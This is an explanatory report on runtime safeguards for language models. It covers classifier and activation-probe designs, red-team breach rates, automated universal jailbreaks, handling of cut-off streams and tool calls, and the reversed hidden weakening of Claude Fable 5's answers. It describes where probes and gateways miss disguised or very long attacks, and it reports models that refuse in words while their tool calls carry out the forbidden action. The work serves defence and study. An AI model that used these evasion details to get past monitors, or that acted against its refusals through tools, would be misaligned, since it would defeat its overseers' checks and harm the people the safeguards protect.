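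Sharma and colleagues also checked whether the answer classifier acted in time. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 attacks, but in 117 of the blocked attacks, harmful information appeared before the system stopped the output. A test that recorded only whether the system blocked each attack would have counted those 117 as successes.

### Reading the prompt and the answer together

Later attackers exploited the separation between prompt and answer, which can each look harmless alone if the meaning of one depends on the other. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that such attacks often make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy even less.

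The researchers therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier. It first evaluates the prompt and can block it. As the model writes, the classifier evaluates the growing answer in batches of tokens, along with the prompt. Caching avoids reprocessing the prompt for each batch. The existing prompt classifier could do this without special training.

Paid attackers tested both the separate classifiers and the exchange classifier. The researchers counted a serious weakness whenever one attack got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, about half the rate.

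The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing because the model that read the answers was larger than the old answer classifier. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the larger model and not from seeing the prompt and answer together.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Most exchanges have nothing to do with weapons, so running the best classifier on all of them wastes compute. A cascade runs a classifier that needs little compute on every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a better classifier. A false alarm at the first stage only triggers a second check.

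In Anthropic's two-stage cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the average is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

so the cascade costs less than half as much as running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 77% of that cost, which makes it the obvious place to look for further savings.

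The whole system used 5.4 times less computing than the exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from a newer second-stage classifier and more efficient software, which had already reduced computing threefold. Attackers found 5 serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts, nearly the same rate as for the exchange classifier.

### Reading the model's internal states

To make the first stage cheaper still, Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with an activation probe. The model has to calculate its internal states anyway to produce each token, and the probe only multiplies those numbers by learned weights and adds them up:

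z_t = u · a_t + b

Here a_t is the list of internal states from all the model's layers at token t, u is the list of learned weights and b is a constant. The function σ turns the score z_t into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, and a positive score means a probability above 50%. For a 27-billion-parameter model, running the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with only 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

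To smooth out isolated high scores, the researchers averaged the latest 16 during training:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

In use, the probe keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

The training labels posed a harder problem because each label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one later turns harmful. The paragraph then appears in the training data once labeled "harmful" and once labeled "harmless". If every token counts equally, training pushes the classifier's score for that paragraph toward a 50% probability of harm.

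Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to tokens with high scores:

loss = Σ_t w_t · ℓ(y, z̄_t), where w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and ℓ is the usual penalty for a wrong probability. τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

Suppose the probe gives the four parts of an exchange scores of −4, −4, −4 and 4, and only the last part is harmful. The last score gets 99.9% of the weight, so the loss is about 0.02. With equal weights, the loss would be 3.0, and training would push up the scores of the harmless beginning. Scoring every part −4 wouldn't avoid the penalty, because the weights would then be equal and the loss would be 4.0.

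If the same four scores came from a harmless exchange, the mistaken 4 would get nearly all the weight, and the loss would be 4.0 instead of 1.0 with equal weights. This heavy penalty for a single false alarm suits streaming.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the cascade's first-stage classifier and almost as well as its second, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Removing either the smoothing or the weighting made the probe worse.

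### Why two different checks work better than two similar ones

A second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two classifiers' scores have errors of equal variance s², with a correlation of ρ between them. The variance of the error in their average is

s² (1 + ρ) / 2

If ρ is 0.9, averaging removes only 5% of the variance. If ρ is 0.3, it removes 35%.

On the attack data, the probe's scores correlated less with the second-stage classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the second-stage classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two separate classifiers, at a lower cost. The final system therefore uses the probe twice. The probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the decision depends on a combined score:

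z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

The classifier can correct the probe's false alarms and help with doubtful cases. But it runs only on exchanges that the probe passes on, so an attack that keeps the probe's score low avoids both checks.

Anthropic suggests that the probe detects things the external classifier can't, and that attackers find internal states harder to manipulate than text. A simpler reason for the lower correlation may be that the probe in these tests used the internal states of Claude Sonnet 4, while the external classifiers were smaller models, so the combination included a different and larger model.

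*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors trained to predict whether a misleading hint or a hidden instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the model's states from the original conversation, while others used the same model's states when it processed a reworded or reformatted copy.

The original states consistently improved the score, but by at most 0.014 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These tasks are very different from detecting weapons advice. Still, the result suggests that much of a probe's value comes from how well the model represents the text, and that a second run over a transcript could recover most of that value.

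### The four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues measured computing relative to their own version of the first system.

| System | Computing | Serious weaknesses | Per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
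| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the last system uses about a fortieth as much computing as the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

Cunningham and colleagues give two refusal figures for the first generation, 0.38% and 0.073%. The first is the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured across 5,000 conversations for the version they published in 2025. The second comes from a version that Anthropic built later for this comparison, with different classifiers and thresholds. Anthropic's claim that refusals fell by 87% is based on the drop from 0.38% to the last system's 0.05%. Compared with 0.073%, the drop is about 32%. The last system also refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it.

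The system flagged 0.05% of queries, or 500 per million, in a month-long trial in which it scored traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so the false positive rate could be lower.

### How strong is the evidence on security?

Finding a second serious weakness in the last system would have doubled its rate to 0.010 per 1,000 attempts, slightly above the rates for the exchange classifier and the cascade. We therefore can't use this test to rank the three newer systems.

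The evidence that the newer systems improve on the first is somewhat stronger. Together, they had 8 serious weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first. If all attempts had been equally likely to succeed, a split at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur less than 5% of the time. Comparing only the last system with the first raises that figure to about 15%. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, but attackers often try thousands of variations on one idea, so the real uncertainty is larger.

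The test conditions also changed. The first system protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two Claude Opus 4, and the last Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the change of model matters little, because the classifiers determine most of the resistance to attack. For the last two systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with marking guides, and raised the top reward to $35,000. The higher reward and extra help should have made attacks more effective, which would make the low rates more impressive. The new questions might have made attacks easier or harder.

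Some attackers are also more capable than the paid participants. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, but experts outside the reward programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Such experts could also find one for the last system, although none was found in about 1,700 hours of testing.

In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated method for developing universal jailbreaks, which it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The method needs only to know whether the system blocked each input, which a hidden review does not reveal.

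*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, reports that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although the testers eventually broke every system they tried. Davies also says the team worked with Anthropic to find and fix attacks on the classifiers. The classifiers thus make attacks take more time and resources, which will deter some attackers but not all.

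A lack of universal jailbreaks doesn't rule out serious narrower ones. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models over a jailbreak that Anthropic described as potentially narrow and non-universal (Willison, 2026).

### Do other developers' results agree?

Google DeepMind found a similar advantage for cascades in detecting prompts that sought help with cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). A probe that passed uncertain cases to the model Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. The probes read only prompts, so the result supports cascades but not Anthropic's case for reading the answer too.

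The same tests exposed a weakness in simple probes. Kramár and colleagues placed harmful requests in prompts that were mostly harmless computer code and often close to a million tokens long. A probe that averaged its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of these requests. One that used the highest running average missed only 1.7%, but wrongly flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts and 75% of harmless conversations about computer security.

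A more elaborate design missed 3.0% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. But when another model disguised the requests as stories, this design missed 42% of them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Cunningham and colleagues limited their probe comparison to 20,000 tokens, so it provides little evidence about very long conversations. Their weighted training might help with those, since neither of DeepMind's simple probes used it.

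False alarms remain a problem for streaming probes too. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), a paper partly by Anthropic staff, reports that these probes often rely on a few high-scoring tokens, so a harmless text that mentions a dangerous substance can set them off. The proposed remedy is to train the probe to require several pieces of evidence.

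The company Reflection AI changed the labels instead. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, point out that one label for a whole exchange can't show whether a probe distinguishes a harmful request from a harmless reply. They split conversations into requests, actions and explanations and labelled each one. They used a version of Anthropic's weighted loss within each piece. In each of three comparisons, the finer labels helped the probe locate harm, but whole-conversation labels were better for deciding whether a conversation contained any harm.

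Anthropic's finished probe also uses information from earlier in the conversation. It detected 93.1% of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text and had no special training for the task. Both used thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations. However, the text-reading models did better on single requests when the researchers allowed few false alarms.

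In a replay of recorded attacks, the probe reduced the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had never faced the probe, so they could not have adapted to it.

### What a probe needs

Only someone who runs the model can use a probe, whereas an application builder can still use an exchange classifier.

The probe itself adds almost no computation, but the serving software also has to get its result before releasing each token, which can slow a busy server. Alfano and colleagues measured this with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared a chip with the model, the median time to first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and the system produced 4.8% less text per second. Giving the probe its own chip reduced that loss to 0.6%, but required a fifth chip for a model that otherwise needed four.

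A new model represents text differently, so it needs a newly trained probe. Even an update to the same model can make a probe less accurate. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested this on two small open models. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run rarely harmed its probes, but fine-tuning caused a large drop in accuracy in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for personal data were affected most, and probes for requests that the model should refuse were affected least.

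The information was usually still present, but in a slightly different form. By mapping the updated model's states back onto the old ones, without new labels, Duan repaired all 111 damaged cases selected for repair. A company that fine-tunes a model should therefore retest its probes before release, but may not have to retrain them.

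## What goes wrong after a stream is cut?

A guard that stops an answer in time still leaves the application with unfinished text. If the application doesn't detect the cutoff, it may show that text to a user as a complete answer, save it or act on it.

### What the application receives

When a classifier stops one of Claude's answers, the application receives a normal response with HTTP status 200, the code for success, rather than an error, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The response lists "refusal" as the stop reason and usually includes a short explanation and one of five categories, which affect the bill.

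| Category | What the classifier suspects | Billed if refused before any output |
|---|---|---|
| cyber | Help with cyberattacks, such as malware | No |
| bio | Help with biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | A request to copy the model's internal reasoning into the answer | Yes |
| general_harms | Another breach of the usage policy | No |

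According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the stop reason field in a stream is empty when the message starts, and a later event fills it in. A program that handles text as it arrives may therefore display or save the partial text before it receives the refusal.

An operator who watches only the error rate will miss refusals too, because each one counts as a success. In batch processing, Anthropic marks a refused item as "succeeded". If a company has Claude summarise 10,000 documents and classifiers refuse 0.05% of them (the rate in Anthropic's trial of its probe), five summaries will be blank or incomplete, but the batch will show no errors. Anthropic advises developers to count refusals separately.

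Other services use other signals. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has separate stop reasons for a refusal, filtered content and a guardrail's intervention. LangWatch's gateway gives no reason when it ends a stream. An application that can switch between providers has to recognise all the signals they use.

### The missing warning

Cutting a stream can make a safe answer unsafe. Suppose someone asks a pharmacy's chatbot how much paracetamol an adult can take. The model writes "You can take 1 gram every four hours" and is about to add "but no more than 4 grams in 24 hours". If a guard stops the answer before the second part, the reader sees a dose without a daily limit. Anyone who followed it day and night would take 6 grams a day, 50% more than the maximum.

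A guard that often raises false alarms could easily stop the answer at this point, because warnings contain the most alarming words. It may give a sentence about overdose and liver failure a higher risk score than the sentence before it, which only states the dose.

The cut also affects later customers if the chatbot saves answers for reuse. Its software collects the text as it arrives, receives no HTTP error and stores the fragment as the answer to a common question. The next customer who asks that question gets the dose from storage, with no sign that anything is missing.

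One of Anthropic's code samples, which assembles a long answer from several requests, could fail in a similar way. Whenever a response reaches the length limit, the program prompts Claude to continue. If a response stops for any other reason, the program returns everything collected so far. So if the second request ends in a refusal, the program returns the first part and any fragment of the second as though the answer were complete.

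To prevent this, a program can hold incoming text temporarily and save it only if the stop reason is "end_turn", which means Claude finished normally. This is safer than checking for a list of bad stop reasons, because the provider may add new ones.

Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial output of a refused answer. For an answer cut off at the length limit, it suggests keeping the text with a notice that it is incomplete. A program that handles both cases the same way will either keep refused output or discard usable text.

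If the reader may have seen the fragment, the application should also tell them that the answer was incomplete and that they shouldn't rely on it. In 2025, Anthropic supplied no message with a refusal, so developers had to write their own. It now supplies an explanation, but the wording can change, so programs should display it without interpreting it.

When advice such as a medication dose is dangerous without its warning, an application can hold back the dose until the warning arrives, like the edit automaton described earlier. It can also instruct the model to give the warning first, so that a cut between the two removes the dose rather than the warning.

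### Resetting the conversation

An application normally sends Claude the whole conversation with each new message. If the conversation still includes the refused turn, the classifier reads that turn again, and Anthropic warns that the refusals will continue. The application has to remove or rephrase the turn, or clear the history.

Suppose a user pastes in a report about a computer virus, gets a refusal, and then asks for a recipe. If the report is still in the history, the service may refuse the recipe too, and the user has no way of knowing why. Anthropic's sample code clears the whole conversation, which is simple but deletes everything useful that came before the report. Removing only the refused turn keeps those earlier messages. Anthropic says that users of Claude's own apps who have turned off automatic switching to another model can edit the blocked message and try again.

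### Who pays for an unfinished answer?

On June 2, 2026, Anthropic stopped charging for requests refused before any output. On September 24, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*, it resumed charging for these refusals in three categories where it had measured few false positives. It says it wants to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It has continued to charge for answers cut off midway, including the prompt and the text already sent.

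Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output. With a 20,000-token prompt and no discount for stored prompts, a refusal before any output costs nothing in the cyber category and 16 cents in the bio category. If the classifier stops the answer after 500 tokens, the customer pays 18 cents in any category. A program that automatically sent the same request five times, with the same result, would spend 90 cents without getting an answer. Anthropic warns that sending a refused request to the same model again usually leads to another refusal. Every attempt, even a free one, also counts toward the customer's usage limits.

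Retrying on another model costs extra because that model has no stored calculations for the conversation. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund for this, which a program must claim within five minutes of the refusal. If Claude had already used tools on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, the program can claim the refund only by having the second model continue the partial answer. If the program instead starts again without the refund, it pays for those tools to run a second time.

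### Half a command

An agent's tool call cannot be released in parts. Suppose an agent is writing the database command "DELETE FROM orders WHERE paid = 0", which deletes unpaid orders. If the stream stops after "orders", the text already written is a valid command that deletes every order.

The format of tool calls gives some protection. Claude writes the details of a call in JSON, a text format with strict rules about quotation marks and brackets. A truncated call usually lacks a closing mark, so the application cannot parse it. By default, Anthropic's servers also hold and validate each value before sending it. Developers can turn this off to receive long values sooner, but may then get invalid or incomplete JSON. Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* tells them to assemble the pieces, read the result only after the call ends, and report an invalid call back to Claude as an error.

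For calls cut off by the length limit, the same documentation mentions repairing the partial input as an option. Doing so with the database command would be reckless, because adding the missing quotation mark and bracket would turn a harmless error into a valid instruction to delete everything.

Complete tool calls can cause trouble too. An answer might contain a finished call to send an email, followed by text that triggers a refusal. If the application runs the call as soon as it arrives, the email goes out even though the application should discard the answer. Anthropic's servers can have another model continue a refused stream, but they pass that model only the text of the partial answer. With no record of the call, the second model might send the email again.

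The application should therefore wait for the stop reason "tool_use" before running anything. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, makes this easier because it delivers only complete messages by default, according to the company's *Stream responses in real-time*.

### Checking a call before it runs

Even a complete tool call needs a check before it runs. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a language-model guard that receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, a description of the tool and its effects, and the full details of each proposed call. The guard doesn't see the agent's reasoning, which could make a bad action seem justified. If the guard blocks the call, fails or takes too long, the call doesn't run.

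A block from this guard ends the agent's whole task, which is wasteful if the agent has only chosen the wrong recipient. The guard in *StepGuard* (2026) sends feedback instead, so the agent can revise the call. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes guards that also give feedback but limit the number of retries. When the retries run out, the guard blocks the call permanently, alerts a person and sends them the full history.

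StepGuard can misjudge a call even when the call is complete. Failure to recognize malicious intent accounted for 19.8% of the unsafe cases it missed. Misunderstood tools, violations of permission or privacy, and risks that built up over several steps each accounted for 17.5%. In about a quarter of its false alarms, the agent had encountered something suspicious and handled it safely.

A service can ask a person to approve the most serious actions before it takes them. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that pauses for approval before it cancels a customer's order. Since September 2026, Anthropic's service for hosted agents has been able to evaluate each call and then run it, deny it or ask for approval.

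Running the prompt check alongside the model is riskier for agents than for chat, where the service can discard the buffered text if the check fails. OpenAI's agent toolkit runs the check in parallel by default, and OpenAI warns that the agent may already have used tools by the time the check fails. Developers can instead make the check finish before the model starts.

### Why text filters miss actions

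A filter that checks only an agent's messages can miss what the agent does. In tests reported in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), some models issued a search call for a harmful request and then declined it in words. A text filter would check only the refusal and let it through. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found the same mismatch in all six models they tested. Even with added safety instructions, models refused in words while their tool calls carried out the forbidden action in 219 cases.

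Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often models that refuse a harmful request in chat also refuse it when they have tools. They tested five open models on 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, written in matched versions with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when the model had tools. Some of this gap may come from wording, because the tool versions of the prompts named specific tools.

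Command R 7B had the lowest rate, 10%, but it used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. Instructions to act safely helped some models much more than others. Compared with neutral instructions, they reduced the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

Many harmful tool calls contain no harmful language. "Transfer 5,000 dollars to account 4471" could be fraud or a rent payment, depending on who authorised it. Gupta and colleagues therefore judged calls with 20 fixed rules about particular tools. One kind flags a call if a required approval is missing or the approval field contains something like "skip_approval". The rules flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model. A rule about a missing approval can only be checked once the call is complete, because the agent might still fill in the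 field at the end.

### Code

Generated code is often long and may later be run, which affects when to check it. AWS's *Best practices for applying Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to code generation workflows* describes a team of 15 developers whose coding assistant stalls mid-answer because the guardrail receives too many requests. The guardrail checks the code every 50 characters, so a 5,000-character function takes 100 checks.

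AWS measures usage in units of up to 1,000 characters for each type of safeguard, and a shorter check still uses a whole unit. With three safeguards, 100 short checks use 300 units, while five checks of 1,000 characters use 15. AWS estimates the team's load at 1,500 checks a second by assuming that every developer's assistant writes a whole function each second. At a more typical 200 characters (about 50 tokens) a second per assistant, the load would be 60.

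AWS recommends checking code at a few important moments instead, such as just before the assistant saves it to a file or commits it (records a finished change in the project's history). Programmers already run automatic tests when they commit code, and a guardrail can run alongside those tests. The guardrail can also skip files that haven't changed since they last passed.

Checking at commit works well for a password accidentally left in the code, if the main danger is that other people will find it in the shared project, but it is too late for code that does damage when it runs. A developer can copy text from the screen between checkpoints, even though AWS describes that text as ephemeral. Coding agents often run their code to test it before committing it, so with an agent, the check should come before the first run.

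AWS's sample code also checks each file in 1,000-character pieces that don't overlap, so it could miss a secret key split across two pieces.

### Live speech

In a voice conversation, a gateway can check what the user says before the model replies. In the process that LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails* describes, speech recognition software transcribes the user's words, and the gateway checks the transcript. If the transcript passes, the gateway tells the model to respond. If it fails, the gateway cancels any response in progress and has the service speak a replacement message.

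This check doesn't cover the model's own speech, which is harder to correct than text on a screen because an application can't remove words the listener has already heard. After a cut, the replacement message should therefore say that the previous statement was incomplete, especially if it was an instruction.

However, speech takes longer to play than to generate, which gives a guard more time. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces 100 tokens, or about 75 words, in two seconds. At 150 words a minute, those words take 30 seconds to say. If a system writes its answer as text before converting it to sound, a guard can check the next several sentences while the first one is playing.

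LiteLLM's example also shows how a simple rule can block harmless speech. The rule blocks the phrase "system update" because attackers may use it when trying to override a model's instructions. A customer who calls a help desk about a failed system update would hear that the service had detected an attack. Explaining the problem again would probably trigger the same message.

### When the gateway fails

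A gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) makes the same point about runtime controls for agents in general, and presents a way to measure how many of an agent's actions a control checks. An operator who sees a gateway block a bad prompt in the chat window therefore cannot assume that it covers the whole application. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing External AI Guardrails End-to-End* (2026) recommends denying all direct access to the model and testing that no background task can still reach it.

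A guardrail may also be missing because of a configuration error. If an operator selects LiteLLM's speech mode for a guardrail that doesn't support it, the gateway records an error and starts without that guardrail. Calls then go through unchecked, though everything appears to work. An automatic test after every restart would reveal the problem by sending a phrase the guardrail should block.

Anthropic points out that the fallback setting does not carry over to model calls made by an agent's tools, and that developers often need it most in the code that handles retries. If the fallback model is overloaded, the user gets the original refusal, so a company needs enough capacity on that model to handle the refusals it expects.

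If the guard itself goes down, the application can either fail open or fail closed. Failing closed is easier to justify for tool calls than for streamed text, because a delayed action usually does less harm than a wrong one. Akka's *How do you apply a guardrail to a response* states that the company's required guardrails fail closed. AI in Testing Daily suggests simulating an outage during a conversation to confirm that the application stops safely and records the failure.

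Guards that work as intended can still make a service unreliable if they often block harmless requests. Before Claude Fable 5's release, the testing company Artificial Analysis ran it on a collection of economically useful tasks. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8% of them. Without a fallback, a flagged request through the API produced no answer. One such refusal can stop an agent from finishing a task that needs dozens of successful steps. An agent and its helpers can also trigger several refusals in a single turn, so Anthropic recommends setting the retry limit per request rather than per turn.

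Misuse by one customer can also affect others who share a gateway, because Anthropic may restrict the whole account. Since October 2026, operators have been able to tell Anthropic which customer each request comes from, so that it can restrict only the one responsible.

An operator can find false alarms before they interrupt anyone by first running a new guard in a mode that records its verdicts without blocking. AI in Testing Daily recommends that this trial include ordinary conversations, borderline questions and longer risky exchanges, because a sentence can score very differently in context than alone.

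## Should answers be altered or rerouted without telling the user?

An application that reads the stop reason can tell its user that a classifier refused the request. But a service can also pass the request to a weaker model, or make the original model give a worse answer than it could, without telling the user. Anthropic weakened some of Claude Fable 5's answers in this way when it released the model in June 2026, and announced within two days that it would stop.

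### Visible fallback at launch

Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic initially reserved for vetted organisations that protect important software. To offer Fable to everyone, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

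Anthropic argued in its launch post that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal. It also acknowledged setting the classifiers cautiously to release the model sooner, so they would catch some harmless requests. Fewer than 5% of sessions fell back to Opus, but the rate depended heavily on the type of work. Anthropic found that 20.9% of attempts fell back to Opus in Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests coding tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts in ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks.

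### What the hidden safeguard changed

Another safeguard covered the development of frontier (the most capable) AI models, including building the systems that train them and designing specialised chips. Anthropic left it out of the launch post and described it only in the system card, a 319-page safety document. The passage is on page 13, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

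Anthropic later replaced that passage, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces it in full. Fable would still answer flagged requests rather than pass them to another model, but the safeguard would limit how useful the answer was without telling the user. Anthropic gave three examples of how the safeguard might do this.

| Method | What it changes | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
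| Prompt modification | The text the model receives | Before generation |
| Steering vectors | The model's internal states | At each step of generation |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | A small set of added or adjusted weights | Developers train the weights in advance, and the model uses them while generating |

Anthropic did not specify which of these methods it used. The revised system card calls the first version a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". All three methods act before the answer exists, so the transport layer has nothing to hold back, cut or replace. The reader receives a complete answer that is consistent with the model's context and lacks the broken sentences that can reveal a filter editing text after generation.

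Anthropic found it hard to weaken a model without side effects. Early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, which the company also monitored as apparent distress. The version it launched did not increase apparent distress.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those few organisations would be affected much more than the average. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, and all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of them, the safeguard would weaken 30% of the answers they received. Companies that develop AI probably send more traffic than average, which would lower that percentage.

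### The reversal

Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that it came both from researchers who oppose Anthropic's closed approach and from safety experts who usually agree with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage".

The critics had two objections, one to the restriction itself and one to its secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who heads a research group called Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own AI research while hindering everyone else's, which would increase its lead. Zvi considered the restriction legitimate but thought hiding it was a serious mistake.

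Anthropic agreed only to end the secrecy, so flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as in the other areas. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the category entirely. In the explanation he quotes, Anthropic wrote, "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," and said that this takes time. It said it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and release them quickly, with very few false positives. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

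A simplified example shows why a visible safeguard has to be broader than a hidden one. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and forbidden requests usually score above 0.8. An attacker who sees every block can keep rewording a request until it scores 0.5. To catch that attacker, the provider has to lower the threshold to 0.5, so harmless requests that score between 0.5 and 0.8 also trigger the safeguard. An attacker who doesn't know about the block has less reason to reword the request, so the provider can leave the threshold at 0.8.

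Anthropic warned Goldman that users might see more false positives after the change. One reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* soon reported being switched to Opus while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The reader thought the answer was good and would not have noticed the switch without the notification.

### How much does secrecy hinder attackers?

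An attacker who sees a block knows that the wording failed, and UK AISI's automated jailbreak method relies on that signal. A weakened answer is much harder to interpret, because it could also be an ordinary mistake by the model.

Suppose Fable normally completes a certain programming task 80% of the time, and 60% when weakened. An attacker would need about 80 attempts with each of two wordings to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between them, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Searching through thousands of wordings would be very expensive.

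A well-funded competitor could still afford a few such comparisons. It could also run the training code that Fable writes and measure its speed, or check whether Fable does worse than Opus on this work but better on other tasks. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* predicted that Chinese developers would learn to recognise weakened answers within hours. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen the model's full ability has nothing to compare the answers with. Either way, a student with one puzzling bug is much less likely to notice the weakening than a company with a testing team.

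Some evidence also suggests that visible safeguards can withstand probing. Anthropic had an automated attacker try to complete short hacking tasks, restarting or backtracking whenever a safeguard blocked it. The attacker completed 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8 and its ordinary safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent about five days applying UK AISI's method to Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable's. It got some individual answers but found no universal jailbreak.

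UK AISI's testers needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about cyberattacks, and about two more days to extend it to some multi-step tasks. The tests still weaken the claim that a safeguard has to be hidden to be effective. Anthropic made the safeguards this resistant partly by blocking a broad range of requests, as one would expect from its explanation of the tradeoff.

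*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* discusses why Anthropic didn't use hidden weakening against cyberattacks too, if it is so effective. In its example, Fable pretends to search a service for flaws and returns only trivial ones. That might frustrate an attacker, but it could do more damage to an honest engineer who asked the model to check their company's own software. The engineer would conclude that the software was safe and might release it. With a visible fallback, the engineer would know to look further.

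### What honest users and researchers lose

People who receive a weakened answer may build on it. A researcher could spend days looking for the cause of slow training code, or publish a negative result about a method that would have worked with better code. Anthropic would reply that its safeguard was narrow and that its terms already forbid using Claude to build competing models. It had also disclosed the policy, though not in the launch post.

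But even a narrowly targeted safeguard can affect safety researchers, because much of their work involves training models or studying their internal states, which can look very similar to frontier development. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* describes safety researchers who became reluctant to use Fable because they couldn't tell whether the safeguard would affect their work. Knowing that Anthropic weakens 0.03% of answers doesn't help someone decide whether to trust a particular answer.

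Secrecy also hides the classifier's mistakes. Users can't report false positives they don't know about, and such reports have helped Anthropic make earlier classifiers more accurate. The company could review a sample of flagged requests itself, but it would often have to guess what the person was working on. Outsiders would also struggle to notice if the safeguard gradually expanded to other subjects.

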